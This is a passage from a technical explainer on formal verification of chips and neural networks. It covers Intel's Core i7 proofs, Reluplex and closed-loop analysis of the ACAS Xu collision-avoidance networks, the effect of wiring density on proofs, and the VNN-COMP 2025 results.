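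Other programs search for an invariant. They use a SAT solver to look for a state that satisfies the desired property but can lead in one step to a state that violates it. If the solver finds one, the program tries to prove that the circuit can never reach that state, adds a condition that rules it out, and runs the solver again. When the solver finds no more such states, the conditions together form an invariant, and the property holds for any number of steps. The search is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

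### From dividers to most of an execution unit

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that most Intel processors of the previous ten years had formally verified floating-point circuits. The verification work started as a research project on the Pentium Pro and became part of product development with the Pentium 4. The proofs for division and square root had to split the computation into its iterations.

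For the Core i7, the team went further and replaced most of the testing of the execution cluster with proof. This large component carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor translates a program. The main method was symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on variables instead of bits, so each wire carries a formula that covers many inputs at once. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, but direct symbolic simulation was enough for most microinstructions.

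The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at any time. Kaivola and colleagues describe this as comparable to an ordinary testing team, perhaps slightly larger. Much of the effort went into writing down exactly what each microinstruction should do. Engineers also had to write an invariant for the control logic by hand, and the team called finding such invariants "something of a black art". The invariant had roughly 800 parts. It was this long because the chip switches off the clocks of idle circuitry to save power, so conditions that would otherwise carry over automatically needed their own proofs.

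Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster, and full-chip testing caught two more that the proofs had missed. In three of these five cases, the formal specification was wrong. In the other two, the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs in time. One wrong specification and its circuit both came from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so the proof succeeded. The team was assessing its own work, but its list of failures makes the account more credible.

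Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a divider. Double-precision division has 2¹²⁸ pairs of operands, and in 2023 engineers reported a proof of it that ran in 7.5 hours after they had split the problem into smaller parts. The proof has to be repeated only if the design changes.

### What chip makers still simulate

Simulation remained the standard method for most of a processor. In the components that fetch instructions, schedule them and handle memory, engineers used proofs only for selected features. *An Experience of Complex Design Validation* (Agbaria, Carmi and colleagues, also from Intel) describes the capacity of formal verification as "insufficient for realistic designs" and combines it with simulation.

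Engineers also use simulation to check that the components work together. A proof about one component assumes that its neighbours behave in certain ways. Kaivola's team turned these assumptions into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and had to revise many of the assumptions as a result. Even so, one of the three escaped bugs was in how two components interacted. The execution cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong result.

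Simulating a chip before it is made is very slow. A simulated Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real one. All the simulation done before manufacture, on a large group of servers, covered no more than a few minutes of the real processor's running time. Pratt estimated that a Pentium dividing random numbers continuously would take about 75 minutes to produce one wrong answer.

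## ACAS Xu: a small aircraft collision-avoidance network

A feedforward network has no loop, so a proof about it resembles a proof about a combinational circuit. The differences are that its wiring is dense and that no designer decided what each unit is for. Bollig's second three-unit network, the one with untidy weights, is small enough to verify by hand. Written out, it computes

0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07,

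where

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂),

h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂),

h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂).

Its three sampled outputs were all close to the larger input. A reasonable specification is that the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.1 for all inputs between 0 and 10.

A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it returns 0. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Three units allow 2³ = 8 choices, but only three can occur here. With inputs between 0 and 10, h₁ is always on. h₃ is on when x₁ is greater than x₂, and h₂ is off only when x₂ is less than about 0.0885x₁, in which case h₃ must be on.

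| Region | Units on | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | h₁, h₂ | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.0885x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.0885x₁ | h₁, h₃ | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 0.853 |

The last column needs only a few calculations, because a linear function on a region with straight edges takes its extreme values at the corners. In the bottom row the larger input is x₁, so the error is 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07. At the corner (10, 0) the error is 0.853, so the network returns 10.853 instead of 10 and the property is false.

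The error exceeds 0.1 wherever 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ is greater than 0.03. This region is a triangle with corners at about (0.38, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 0.79), and it covers 3.8% of the square. The property holds whenever both inputs are at least 0.8, so testing all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10 would find no failures. The property fails because h₂ switches off too early. At (10, 0), h₂ should contribute −0.84 to the output, but ReLU makes its contribution 0.

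The same method, called case splitting, settles any question of this form about any ReLU network. A computer lists the combinations of on and off units and solves a linear program for each, but every additional unit can double the number of combinations.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses sensor data about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to give its own aircraft one of five instructions: a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

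The designers first used numerical optimisation to find the best instruction for many situations and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Neural networks trained to imitate the table need less than three megabytes.

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height. Each network takes five numbers:

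- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The network returns a score for each instruction, and the system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Six fully connected layers of 50 ReLU units each lie between the inputs and the scores. The 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

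Unlike most learned systems, these networks can be compared with a reference table. But the table covers only a finite grid of situations, and a network must also give instructions for those in between. Even agreement with the table would not prove that the aircraft stay apart. The developers had tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters before the networks existed, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks whose inputs vary continuously.

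### How Reluplex postpones the splits

Reluplex is a program based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex assigns a number to every variable and repeatedly corrects variables that lie outside their permitted range. It cannot handle ReLU because ReLU isn't linear. Reluplex therefore represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows them to have values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

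In an example adapted from Katz and colleagues, a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units' outgoing values, so the program raises one of them, that of ReLU(x), to 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out. The program repairs the mismatch by raising the incoming value to 0.5.
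4. The incoming value is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The other unit then has −0.5 going in and 0 coming out, which is correct.

Every condition now holds, so the program has found a solution without splitting on either unit. On larger networks, repairing one variable often makes another violate a condition, and the program may keep repeating the same repairs. After repairing the same unit five times, it splits on that unit, trying "on" and "off" separately.

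Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it runs. If the input to a unit can only be positive, the unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest. When the program reaches a contradiction, it identifies the split responsible and can sometimes undo several splits at once, a technique borrowed from SAT solvers.

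Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the linear programming package Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi took about a second when it could avoid splitting and ran out of time when it had to split. All eight questions had solutions, so the comparison gives little idea of how well the solvers would prove that no solution exists.

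Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restores its equations from the originals if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### The proof that the problem is hard, and its repair

*Reluplex* also contains a proof that searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which makes verification itself coNP-complete. The proof shows how to build any logical formula as a network. NOT x is again 1 − x, as in the algebra for multipliers, and an OR of three inputs is

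1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The OR of three values is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. SAT remains NP-complete for formulas that join many such ORs by AND. If a formula has n ORs, the network adds up their outputs, and the formula is true exactly when the total is n. A fast method for finding an input that gives this total would therefore solve SAT quickly.

The difficulty is that a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. To exclude such values, Katz and colleagues added units for each input x that compute

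ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was supposed to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this part of the proof does not work. At x = ½ both terms are 0, which the condition allows. If every input is ½, then q₁ + q₂ + q₃ is always 1.5 and every OR comes out as 1, so even a contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. It is enough to require that the result equal ε exactly, since only x = 0 and x = 1 achieve this.

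The other half of the proof also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate that NP requires, but they did not show that some counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which units are on as the certificate. Given that list, a linear program finds a suitable input quickly, and a standard theorem limits how many digits that input needs.

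The theorem therefore stands, and Sälzer and Lange never doubted it. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved quickly if the number of ReLU units is limited. The hard part is evidently deciding which units are on.

A similar construction is used to test verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes 100 networks built from random formulas. Their creator knows in advance which formulas have solutions, so a wrong answer exposes a bug in the verifier.

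### Ten properties and their cost

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times are totals over all the networks for which the program reached an answer.

| | Situation | Required output | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Good score for "clear of conflict" | Proved for 41 networks, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2 | Much the same | "Clear of conflict" not the worst | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
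| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Some turn | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Some turn | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | – |
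| 8 | Large vertical separation, last instruction weak left | Weak left or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last instruction weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The range of inputs explains much of the difference in time, because a wider range leaves more units that could be either on or off. Size cannot explain it, since all these networks have 300 units and the same wiring. Property 4 covers a small range and took about five minutes per network, while property 7 covers every possible value of all five inputs, and the program could not solve it. The effect is clearer in the robustness tests. For one input to one network, proving that the instruction stays the same took 6 seconds when the permitted change was 0.01 and four hours when it was 0.1.

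Even the hardest of these proofs required far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases. For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks.

Two of the properties were false, for different reasons. The developers decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous instruction. The specification was wrong in this case, as it was for several of the bugs that formal proof missed in Intel's Core i7. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

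### The same networks in 2025

The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six properties to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. All seven competing tools entered this benchmark. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, while Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1, more than 80 times as long.

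The organisers chose the two-minute limit to fit the whole set into six hours, so it does not measure the tools' speed. The limit also applies to runs on newer hardware, including graphics processors. But it would have made little sense in 2017, when some of these problems took days.

Several of the newer tools split the input range as well as the units. Halving each of the five input ranges gives 32 smaller boxes. Within a small box, quick estimates of each unit's range often show that most units are always on or always off. This works because ACAS Xu has so few inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving all their ranges would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

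Another set of problems in the competition comes from ReluSplitter, a program that takes a network and a property and makes the property harder to prove without changing what the network computes. It replaces units that are always on or always off with units that may be either. Its developers used ACAS Xu as one of their starting points because they found many existing problems either too easy or too hard for modern tools. The effect is similar to that of the rewriting that obscured the adders inside multipliers.

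### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes many. The network gives an instruction, the aircraft turns, and a second later its new position is part of the next input. The previous instruction also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The networks have no memory, but they form a loop with the two aircraft. Closed-loop verification analyzes this whole loop.

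Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that this loop is safe. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. An encounter begins with the aircraft farther apart than the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

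Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. With these steps there are 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the instruction that was in force. The equations of motion for one second are linear, so this calculation is exact.
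4. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network really would have given that instruction.
5. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that set of collisions. If the search reaches a state outside the system's range, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision.
6. Replay any such encounter without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the fault is real. If not, repeat the search with smaller steps.

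The method doesn't require reasoning about ReLU units, because it only runs the networks. It would work for a network of any size or type, as long as the network has few enough inputs to round. In a sense, it turns the networks back into a table like the one they replaced.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second (96 miles per hour) and the intruder at 1,113 feet per second. The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

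In a more worrying case, an intruder was coming up from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, had already cleared its path. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. When they were 54,500 feet apart, the network commanded a weak right turn. It kept the aircraft turning right for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, until the two were 254 feet apart.

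Bak and Tran think another collision probably resulted from the way the network receives the intruder's direction. An intruder directly behind the aircraft is at both −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crossed that line, the number given to the network jumped by 360, though the intruder had hardly moved, and the instruction switched from weak left to strong right.

### Why the earlier proofs did not exclude these collisions

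The proofs about single decisions were correct, but most covered small sets of situations, and some of those situations came too late for the network's advice to prevent a collision. Property 3 guarantees a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, but only if the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds they are less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Property 5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet, which Bak and Tran would already count as a collision.

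Property 6 comes closest to excluding the encounter in which the network turned the aircraft back into danger. It guarantees "clear of conflict" for intruders between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away that are not ahead of the aircraft, and Reluplex took 50 hours to prove it for the same network that advised the first harmful turn. The proof covers the distance, direction and speeds at that moment, but not the intruder's heading. The property applies only to intruders flying within about 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the aircraft's, and this intruder's heading was 17 degrees from the aircraft's own.

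Extending the property to all headings would not have worked, because an intruder approaching from behind may well be on a collision course, in which case turning is right. Whether a turn is right depends on where both aircraft will be a minute later, after dozens of further instructions, which is hard to express as a condition on one input and one output. Katz and colleagues were aware of this gap and suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check that following the instructions prevents collisions.

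Simulation also tends to miss these faults. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft flew at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When their heights differed at first, collisions averaged about one in 14 batches. Nearly all the collisions involved a very fast intruder and a slow ownship, the aircraft guided by the network. In the same-height simulations, no ownship faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882. When the heights differed, the simulations produced no collisions above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

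A common way to judge collision-avoidance systems is to compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system has no collisions for part of the range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For the fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second used in an earlier study, a proof took about a minute. That study had needed 227 hours of processor time for a simpler system with smaller networks, although its method could also account for sensor errors and pilot delays.

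These proofs apply to the rounded system, and the original networks could still behave differently between the rounded values. The proofs also assume that the intruder never turns. The analysis checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that known methods could cover the moments between checks by enlarging the sets of states to allow for the motion during each second.

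## Image classifiers: how size and dense wiring slow the proof

Splitting the input range into small boxes helps with ACAS Xu but is impractical for a classifier of colour photographs. For such a classifier, the amount of computation a proof needs depends heavily on how the network's units are connected. Circuit engineers studied how wiring affects proofs long before anyone tried to verify a neural network.

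### Cut-width

Chip makers test every chip for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0. For each possible defect, a program looks for an input on which the defective circuit and a good one give different outputs. This is equivalence checking with two nearly identical circuits, and finding such an input is an NP-complete problem. But when Prasad, Chong and Keutzer (1999), in *Why is ATPG easy?*, gave a SAT solver about 11,000 of these problems, it solved over 90% of them in less than a hundredth of a second each. Some had more than 15,000 variables. (ATPG stands for automatic test pattern generation.)

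They explain this by a property called cut-width. If a circuit's gates and inputs are arranged in a row, in any order, the width of that arrangement is the largest number of signals that cross any one gap between neighbours. The circuit's cut-width is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves.

Suppose a solver assigns values from left to right along the row. The part of the problem still to the right of a gap depends on the earlier choices only through the signals that cross the gap. In one of the paper's examples, five variables lie to the left of a gap and a single signal crosses it. The five variables have 32 combinations of values, but only the value of the crossing signal matters to the rest of the circuit. If the solver stores each remaining problem that it has found to have no solution, it never has to search the same one twice. Prasad and colleagues proved that such a solver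 needs time at most proportional to

n · 2^(2kW),

where n is the number of variables, W is the cut-width and k is the largest number of gates that read any one signal. The size of the circuit appears only as a factor, while the cut-width is in the exponent. If the cut-width grows no faster than the logarithm of the size, the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size.

A ripple-carry adder has a very small cut-width. When the inputs for each column sit beside the cell that adds them, only the carry runs from one cell to the next. A few more wires run inside each cell, so the cut-width is the same for 8 bits as for 8,000.

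Prasad and colleagues estimated the cut-width of 57 benchmark circuits and found that it grew roughly as the logarithm of the circuit's size. They left out three circuits, two of them because their program for arranging the gates could not handle them. One of those two, C6288, is a 16-bit multiplier, a kind of circuit that SAT solvers handle badly, so the result doesn't cover the most awkward case. The formula also describes a simplified solver and gives only an upper limit on its running time, so a large cut-width does not prove that a problem is hard. Still, the result partly explains why solvers handle enormous industrial formulas so easily, which had puzzled Vardi.

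The formula gives no useful bound for a fully connected layer. Suppose n units feed n others, with each unit treated as one gate. However the units are lined up, all n signals cross the gap just after the leftmost unit of the second layer, because that unit and the second-layer units to its right all receive every signal. The cut-width is therefore at least n. With n = 1,000, each signal also goes to 1,000 units, and the formula's upper bound on time is more than 2^2,000,000 steps.

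### Networks made of logic gates

A ReLU network differs from an adder in its arithmetic as well as its wiring, because it calculates with real numbers. A binarised network removes the difference in arithmetic. Its weights are all −1 or 1, and each hidden unit outputs one of two values. For example, a unit with weights 1, −1 and 1 might output 1 when at least two of a, NOT b and c are true. Each unit flips the inputs whose weight is −1, counts the true results and compares the count with a threshold. Inverters, adders and a comparator can do this, so the whole network is a combinational circuit with dense wiring.

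Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, treated binarized networks as hardware. They described each network in a chip design language, used standard design software to turn it into a formula and passed the formula to a SAT solver. The networks recognised handwritten digits or German traffic signs. They used the solver to check whether any image could give two classes, such as "priority road" and "stop", a high score at once.

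For a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, this direct translation ran out of memory on a machine with 250 gigabytes. Cheng and colleagues then had units share work where they could, which they call factoring. If two units have the same weights for the same three inputs, the circuit can count those inputs once and use the result twice. Finding the best way to share the counts is itself NP-hard, so their program takes the largest saving it can find at each stage. Two units with random weights of −1 and 1 have the same weight for about half of their inputs, so there is plenty to share. Factoring would rarely help with ordinary weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which are almost never equal.

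The table shows selected results. The score is the level that both classes had to reach, and the solver had 90 minutes for each question.

| Hidden units | Score | Answer | Direct | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 30% | Such an image exists | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| 3 × 100 | 60% | Such an image exists | Unfinished | 10 min 50 s |
| 3 × 100 | 90% | Proved impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
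| 3 × 500 | 40% | Such an image exists | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| 3 × 500 | 60% | Unknown | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| 3 × 500 | 95% | Proved impossible | 31 min | 41 min |
| 3 × 1,000 | 40% | Such an image exists | Out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Factoring cut most solving times by at least half, but it slowed one of the only two proofs. For the largest network, the solver answered four questions, each by finding an image. Finding an image is usually easier than proving that none exists, so these results don't show that the method can prove anything about a network of that size. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the unanswered question was hard because 60% is close to the score at which the answer changes from yes to no.

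### What happens when connections are removed

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) came close to a controlled experiment on density. They trained the same small binarised network to recognise handwritten digits in two ways, both of which removed many connections by setting their weights to 0. The network's first two layers are convolutional, so each unit reads only a small patch of the image or previous layer, and units at different positions share weights. The last two layers are fully connected.

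The property was local robustness, which holds if changing each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range never alters the network's answer. The solver had an hour for each of 40 test images.

| | Ternary quantisation | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights in the whole network | 81% | 84% |
| in layer 1 (convolutional) | 16% | 91% |
| in layer 2 (convolutional) | 40% | 90% |
| in layer 3 (fully connected) | 84% | 83% |
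| in layer 4 (fully connected) | 36% | 92% |
| Mean solving time | 756 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Longest solving time | 1 hour (the limit) | 0.007 seconds |
| Accuracy on test images | 97.59% | 97.35% |

The two networks have the same layout, nearly the same accuracy and nearly the same total number of connections removed, but one took over 300,000 times as long to verify. Layer 3 contains most of the weights, so it largely determines that total. The networks differ mainly in their convolutional layers, which use each weight at many positions, so a single non-zero weight there creates many connections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the same comparison gave 0.267 seconds against 0.003. Removing connections in the right places helps in both cases, but by very different amounts.

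The units' thresholds also affected how long the proof took. A larger network still took an average of 2,443 seconds per digit, although 82% of its weights were 0. Jia and Rinard then changed the training to lower the thresholds. The average threshold fell from 148 active inputs to about 3, and the average time fell to 0.009 seconds, while the share of zero weights rose only to 89%. For a unit with 300 inputs and a threshold of 3, the solver can determine the output as soon as four inputs are active, but with a threshold of 148 it may have to fix about half the inputs before it can infer anything about the unit.

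These gains had a price. The lower thresholds reduced accuracy on the digits from 98.9% to 97.0%, and on CIFAR-10 from 53.9% to 38.8%.

Part of the speed also came from the solver. A standard SAT solver needs each counting condition rewritten as a long list of ORs. Jia and Rinard modified one to keep running counts instead, which made it more than a hundred times faster on these networks.

Jia and Rinard compared their results with published figures for ordinary networks of the same layout. For the smaller network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, verification took an average of 0.027 seconds per image for the binarised version and 66 seconds for the ordinary one. But the binarised network classified only 46.6% of the test images correctly, against 61.1% for the ordinary one. Its verifiable accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly and provably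 kept classifying correctly under such changes, was 26.1%, against 45.9%. Jia and Rinard describe verifiable accuracy as comparable in most cases, and for larger changes it was. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested binarised networks on handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance. They concluded that the shorter verification time might justify the difficulty of training these networks.

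### How dense wiring loosens the bounds

Verifiers for ordinary networks usually begin with bound propagation. Given a range for every input, they calculate a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output. In the simplest version, each range is an interval. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 0 and 2. This method is very fast, but it loses the information that several units depend on the same inputs.

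Leave out the ReLUs for a moment and take a layer that computes

u = x₁ + x₂,

v = x₁ − x₂.

A second layer with the same weights computes u + v and u − v. With inputs between −1 and 1, both u and v lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts u + v between −4 and 4. But u + v is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic includes the case where u and v are both 2, which is impossible because u is 2 only when x₂ is 1 and v is 2 only when x₂ is −1.

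The error is worse in wider layers. Let A be an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose square is n times the identity matrix. The layer above is the case n = 2, and such matrices exist for every power of two. If every input lies between −ε and ε, interval arithmetic gives ±nε after one layer and ±n²ε after two. The true range after two layers is ±nε, since A²x = nx. The bounds are too wide by a factor of n, and each further pair of layers multiplies this factor by n. With 64 units per layer, the intervals after six layers are 64³, or 262,144, times too wide.

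A layer that only rearranges its inputs keeps the intervals exact, however many such layers are stacked, because each output has exactly the range of one input. Like the dense layer, it loses no information and is trivial to undo, but interval arithmetic fails only on the dense layer.

The matrix A is an extreme case because its signs are arranged so that nearly everything cancels. With random signs, two layers make the intervals too wide by a factor of about 1.25√n, or roughly 40 for 1,000 units.

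The error arises because an input affects a later unit along several paths, and their effects partly cancel. A dense network has n such paths over every two layers, while in a sparse network, paths that separate may never meet again. Prasad and colleagues observed that circuits with reconvergence, the engineering term for paths that separate and then meet again, also tend to have a larger cut-width.

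### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

A better method, linear relaxation, stores a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. It would record u as x₁ + x₂ and v as x₁ − x₂, add them and get 2x₁ exactly. The ReLU units cause the only errors. If a unit is always on or always off over the permitted inputs, its output is still a linear formula. If the value z entering the unit can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU function by two straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. The upper line is

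u(z − l) / (u − l).

Take a network with the same two sums as before, now with ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is never more than 2.5. The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. In the linear relaxation, z lies between −2 and 2 for both units, so the upper line for each is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is closer to the true maximum but still above 2.5, so the result is inconclusive.

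The verifier now has to split on the units whose state is undecided, much as Reluplex did.

1. If the first unit is off, y is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which cannot exceed 2. This case is finished.
2. If the first unit is on, the bound is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. This can still be as large as 3, so the verifier also splits on the second unit.
3. If both units are on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
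4. If the first is on and the second is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

All the cases are now below 2.5, so the property holds. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. It can skip a whole group of cases once the group's bound is good enough to prove the property. Dense wiring loosens the bounds, which leaves more units undecided, so the verifier has to split more often.

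The current tools refine each of these steps. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds as far as it can, and calculates the bounds on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, also learns from contradictions, as SAT solvers do.

### The 2025 competition

These two programs came first and second among the seven ranked tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers observed that the best tools seem to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

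The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. The table shows some of them.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 |
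| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs, most of their weights are 0, and specialised algorithms can verify them quickly. The properties for VGG-16 covered changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Changing one pixel leaves most of the early units unchanged, so a proof about that change covers only a tiny part of what the network can do.

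The six-hour limit on each set of problems left 20 seconds for each question about a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 480 seconds for the traffic signs. In the 16 main sets, the tools reached these numbers of correct answers:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
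| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 1,872 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 1,101 |

SobolBox samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this approach as unsound, so SobolBox doesn't belong in the second column in the same sense as the others.

The totals are also a poor guide to progress on large networks, because 1,080 of the problems came from the sentence classifiers alone, which have one hidden layer of 128 units. The official score does not measure how much remains unsolved either. It compares each tool with the best tool on each set, so a tool could get full marks on a set after solving only a few of its problems.

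For image classifiers, the share of problems solved in each set depends on how its problems were chosen. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a basic version of bound propagation could already handle. Jia and Rinard's comparison figures give some idea of the unsolved share without such a selection. With two minutes per image, an exact verifier for ordinary networks left 9.6% of the problems unfinished for a larger CIFAR-10 network, and 24.1% for a digit-recognition network tested with much bigger changes to the images. Those figures are several years old, and newer tools would probably do better.

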